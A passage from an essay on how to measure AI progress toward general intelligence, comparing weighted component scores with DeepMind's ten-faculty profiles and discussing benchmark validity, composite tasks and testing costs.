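| Three memory components (out of 30) | 8 | 24 |
| Other seven components (out of 70) | 49 | 37 |
| Total with ten equal components | 57% | 61% |
| Total with memory counted once | 65% | 56% |

The rival wins under the first weighting and GPT-5 wins under the second, although both use equal weights. In the discussion below Goertzel and Wigmore's *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the general point that different systems will come out ahead depending on how one weights the tests.

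GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten components, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But GPT-5's distance from 100% depends on the weights, and counting memory once moves it eight points closer to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that a system with 90 points could still have no long-term memory, and recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

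Evaluators can base the weights on evidence if they have a particular use in mind. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees to choose the most important activities in their jobs and divide 100 points among the abilities each activity requires. Nearly every activity drew heavily on the same few abilities, including planning, knowledge, working memory and language. An employer could use these weights to choose an AI system. But the right weights for a claim about generality depend on Q, the weighted list of tasks, and nobody has settled what Q is.

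### A profile in place of a total

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose scoring AI systems separately on ten faculties, without combining the scores into a total. The faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses), problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would test each faculty with several secret tasks in different formats, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty.

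Evaluators who report a profile don't have to weigh one faculty against another, but they still have to combine the tasks within each faculty and need a rule for deciding which profiles count as general. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real-world situations, and that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence.

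This standard is stricter than it sounds. If people's scores on n faculties follow a normal distribution and all correlate 0.50 with one another, roughly as human test scores do, the chance that a person is above the median on all of them is 1/(n + 1). With ten faculties, only one person in eleven would meet the standard. The other ten people score below the median on at least one faculty, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would equal or beat half of people on any one faculty, but it would equal or beat only one person in eleven on all ten.

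Requiring success on every faculty also makes the result more sensitive to errors in individual tests. If each of ten tests independently has a 5% chance of wrongly placing a capable system below the median, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Adding up the ten scores reduces the effect of one bad test, but may hide a real gap in the system's abilities.

The two groups also disagree about what to test. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and don't mind how it stores information. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools when they test memory, and regard looking things up in a database as a workaround that hides a weakness. An assistant that searches its notes on earlier conversations could therefore score well on memory under the first approach and poorly under the second. Burnell and colleagues admit that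 their approach has a drawback, because a system that can search the internet for a historical fact isn't using its memory.

The DeepMind paper profiles only hypothetical systems. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which has a similar aim, tested real ones and found that leading language models beat all three groups of human participants on 9 of 13 cognitive functions but lagged in metacognition and self-awareness. Each model's scores spanned 45 points on average, compared with 9 for each human group. Part of that difference may arise because a group's average hides its members' individual strengths and weaknesses. Still, the difference suggests that an overall average would describe a model less well than a person.

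### Each subtest still needs a theory

Many of the tests that DeepMind's framework requires did not exist when it came out. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which introduced the framework, announced $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing. One winner of the executive functions track was Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games that zxsimon describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*.

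In one of these games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may need a new strategy. In theory, a player who can't switch lacks flexibility. Some of the play fits this well. Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. But other models lost because they reasoned badly at the start. Both problems lead to a low score, so only the record of play shows whether flexibility was the problem.

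Some leading models also failed at Turn Bench, a set of battle games that all five human testers found easy. Five people aren't a representative sample, and zxsimon acknowledges that nobody has shown that success at these games carries over to real work. A battery that contained Turn Bench would need evidence on both points, just as ARC-AGI does.

The list of abilities also needs a justification. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, like g, comes from differences among people, so it misses abilities that almost all adults share, such as object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. When Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems, mostly small or older ones, object permanence was the weakest of eight dimensions. Hendrycks and colleagues don't list it separately, although one of their tests involves judging whether the events in a video are physically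 plausible. Burnell and colleagues also drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, so their list depends less on how people differ. They expect the list to need revision, because AI systems may develop abilities that people don't have.

A battery with thousands of questions may still fail to separate the abilities it is meant to measure. Prunty and colleagues started with 18 abilities and a battery of 19,535 questions. They dropped two abilities because the two language models that rated the questions gave conflicting ratings of how much each question required those abilities. They then merged the other 16 into eight because questions that required one ability tended to require certain others too, and adding more questions of the same sort would not have separated them.

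### What is known about the parts

Evaluators often build large batteries from existing benchmarks, so the batteries inherit the benchmarks' faults. The best evidence on how common these faults are comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted one. For 53.4%, the developers gave some evidence or argument for construct validity. Bean and colleagues applied a loose standard here, counting even suggestions that a design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

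These figures are approximate, since experts who independently reviewed the same papers agreed only moderately. They also describe what developers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has argued that it is. So Branford and Kraft (2026) go too far in *The Benchmark Trap* when they conclude from the review that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The review does show that users often have no stated reason to trust the score.

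Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define the phenomenon, and say what the definition leaves out.
- Measure only that phenomenon, for instance by checking separately whether models can produce the required answer format.
- Choose questions that represent the whole range of the task.
- State the limitations of any reused data.
- Keep some questions secret and check whether models have seen the others.
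- Report uncertainty when comparing models.
- Study the errors to see whether they come from the ability in question.
- Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

They apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and find it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. It is weaker as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension. Models have also done much worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems were in their training data. Hendrycks and colleagues accept a score above 95% on GSM8K as enough for both arithmetic points if the model passes checks for memorization. This is a sensible use of GSM8K, but it depends on the checks.

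### Passing every part and failing the whole

Even ten valid subtests might not add up to a valid test of general intelligence. In their 2011 post, Goertzel and Jared Wigmore suppose that human-level intelligence requires ten components that work only in close cooperation. A system with eight of them might be badly impaired, and a system with six might be able to do hardly anything. They also suppose that for any single task, a simple program written for that task does better than the six-component system. Specialised programs would then score higher on every test of partial progress, and a researcher who is more than halfway to general intelligence may have no test results that show it.

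The same objection applies to a battery of separate subtests. Someone could connect ten specialised programs to a switch that sends each question to the right one. The combined system might pass every subtest but fail to handle a customer's complaint by phone, which requires listening, remembering the last call and working out what the customer wants, all at the same time.

Goertzel and Wigmore say that they "haven't proved anything", and GPT-5 is evidence against the strong form of their hypothesis. It scored zero on memory storage and 4 or less on four other components, yet people found it useful for a great many things, so a system can evidently do a lot without some human abilities. But this doesn't undermine the weaker point that success on separate subtests leaves open whether a system can combine the abilities.

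The natural reply is to include tasks that require several abilities at once. Two of DeepMind's ten faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are composites for this reason. Hendrycks and colleagues also ask models to watch a film and answer questions about it, which requires hearing, vision and working memory.

Composite tasks help, but they bring back the problem of sampling. Ten abilities form 45 pairs, 120 triples and more than a thousand combinations of all sizes, so evaluators can test only a few. They need a theory, or a sample of real work, to decide which ones. The results are also harder to interpret. If a task needs six abilities and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a system that combines them perfectly will still succeed in only 0.9⁶ = 53% of attempts. Only a much lower rate, such as 10%, would be a sign that the system has trouble combining abilities.

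Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, described the same difficulty in a comment on the 2011 post. Psychologists can reliably detect that a patient with a brain injury has trouble planning, but because planning depends on many processes, they often can't tell which one the injury has damaged. Simpler tasks would help locate the damage, but they are also the tasks a narrow AI system is most likely to solve. An evaluator therefore needs simple tasks to explain failures and composite tasks to check that the system can combine the abilities it shows on the simple ones.

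### What the two designs cost

Comparing AI systems with people costs much more when the battery is large. At ARC Prize's lowest rate of $115 for a 90-minute session, testing 400 people for one session costs $46,000. If each of DeepMind's ten faculties needed three half-hour tasks, every participant would need ten sessions, and the total would be $460,000, excluding the cost of writing the questions. Some abilities, such as remembering a story two days later, also take time to test regardless of the budget.

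Running the models is expensive too. Turn Bench has eight variants with 100 scenarios each, and a game can last 20 turns or more, so a full run could take 16,000 requests to a model to measure part of one faculty. To save money, zxsimon made the software stop a game once the model could no longer win, and award an early win in the farm games once the model had switched to the right strategy. The early wins are accurate only if a model that switches correctly would have gone on to win.

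Expensive tests need funders, and the organisations with the most money are often the developers whose models are being tested. Branford and Kraft give the example of the FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI paid for its creation, and the two companies involved kept this secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. An independent check, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, would reduce this risk but add to the cost.

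A larger battery isn't always better. Bean and colleagues note that a small, well-sampled set of questions can be more valid than a large one and cheaper to run.

A large battery remains useful for longer than a small one, but it becomes narrower as developers master one component after another. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing in 2025, so those 20 points can't separate it from any stronger model, though the points for memory storage still could. A small battery goes out of date all at once. Eight months after its release, ARC-AGI-3 could no longer separate the strongest systems.

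Hendrycks and colleagues try to slow this down by specifying abilities rather than a fixed set of questions, so that evaluators can always use the best tests available. This makes scores harder to compare. If one evaluator gives a model 57 points in 2025 and another gives its successor 70 points with different tests in 2027, part of the difference may come from the tests. To find out how much, someone would have to run the old model on the new tests, if its developer still offers it.
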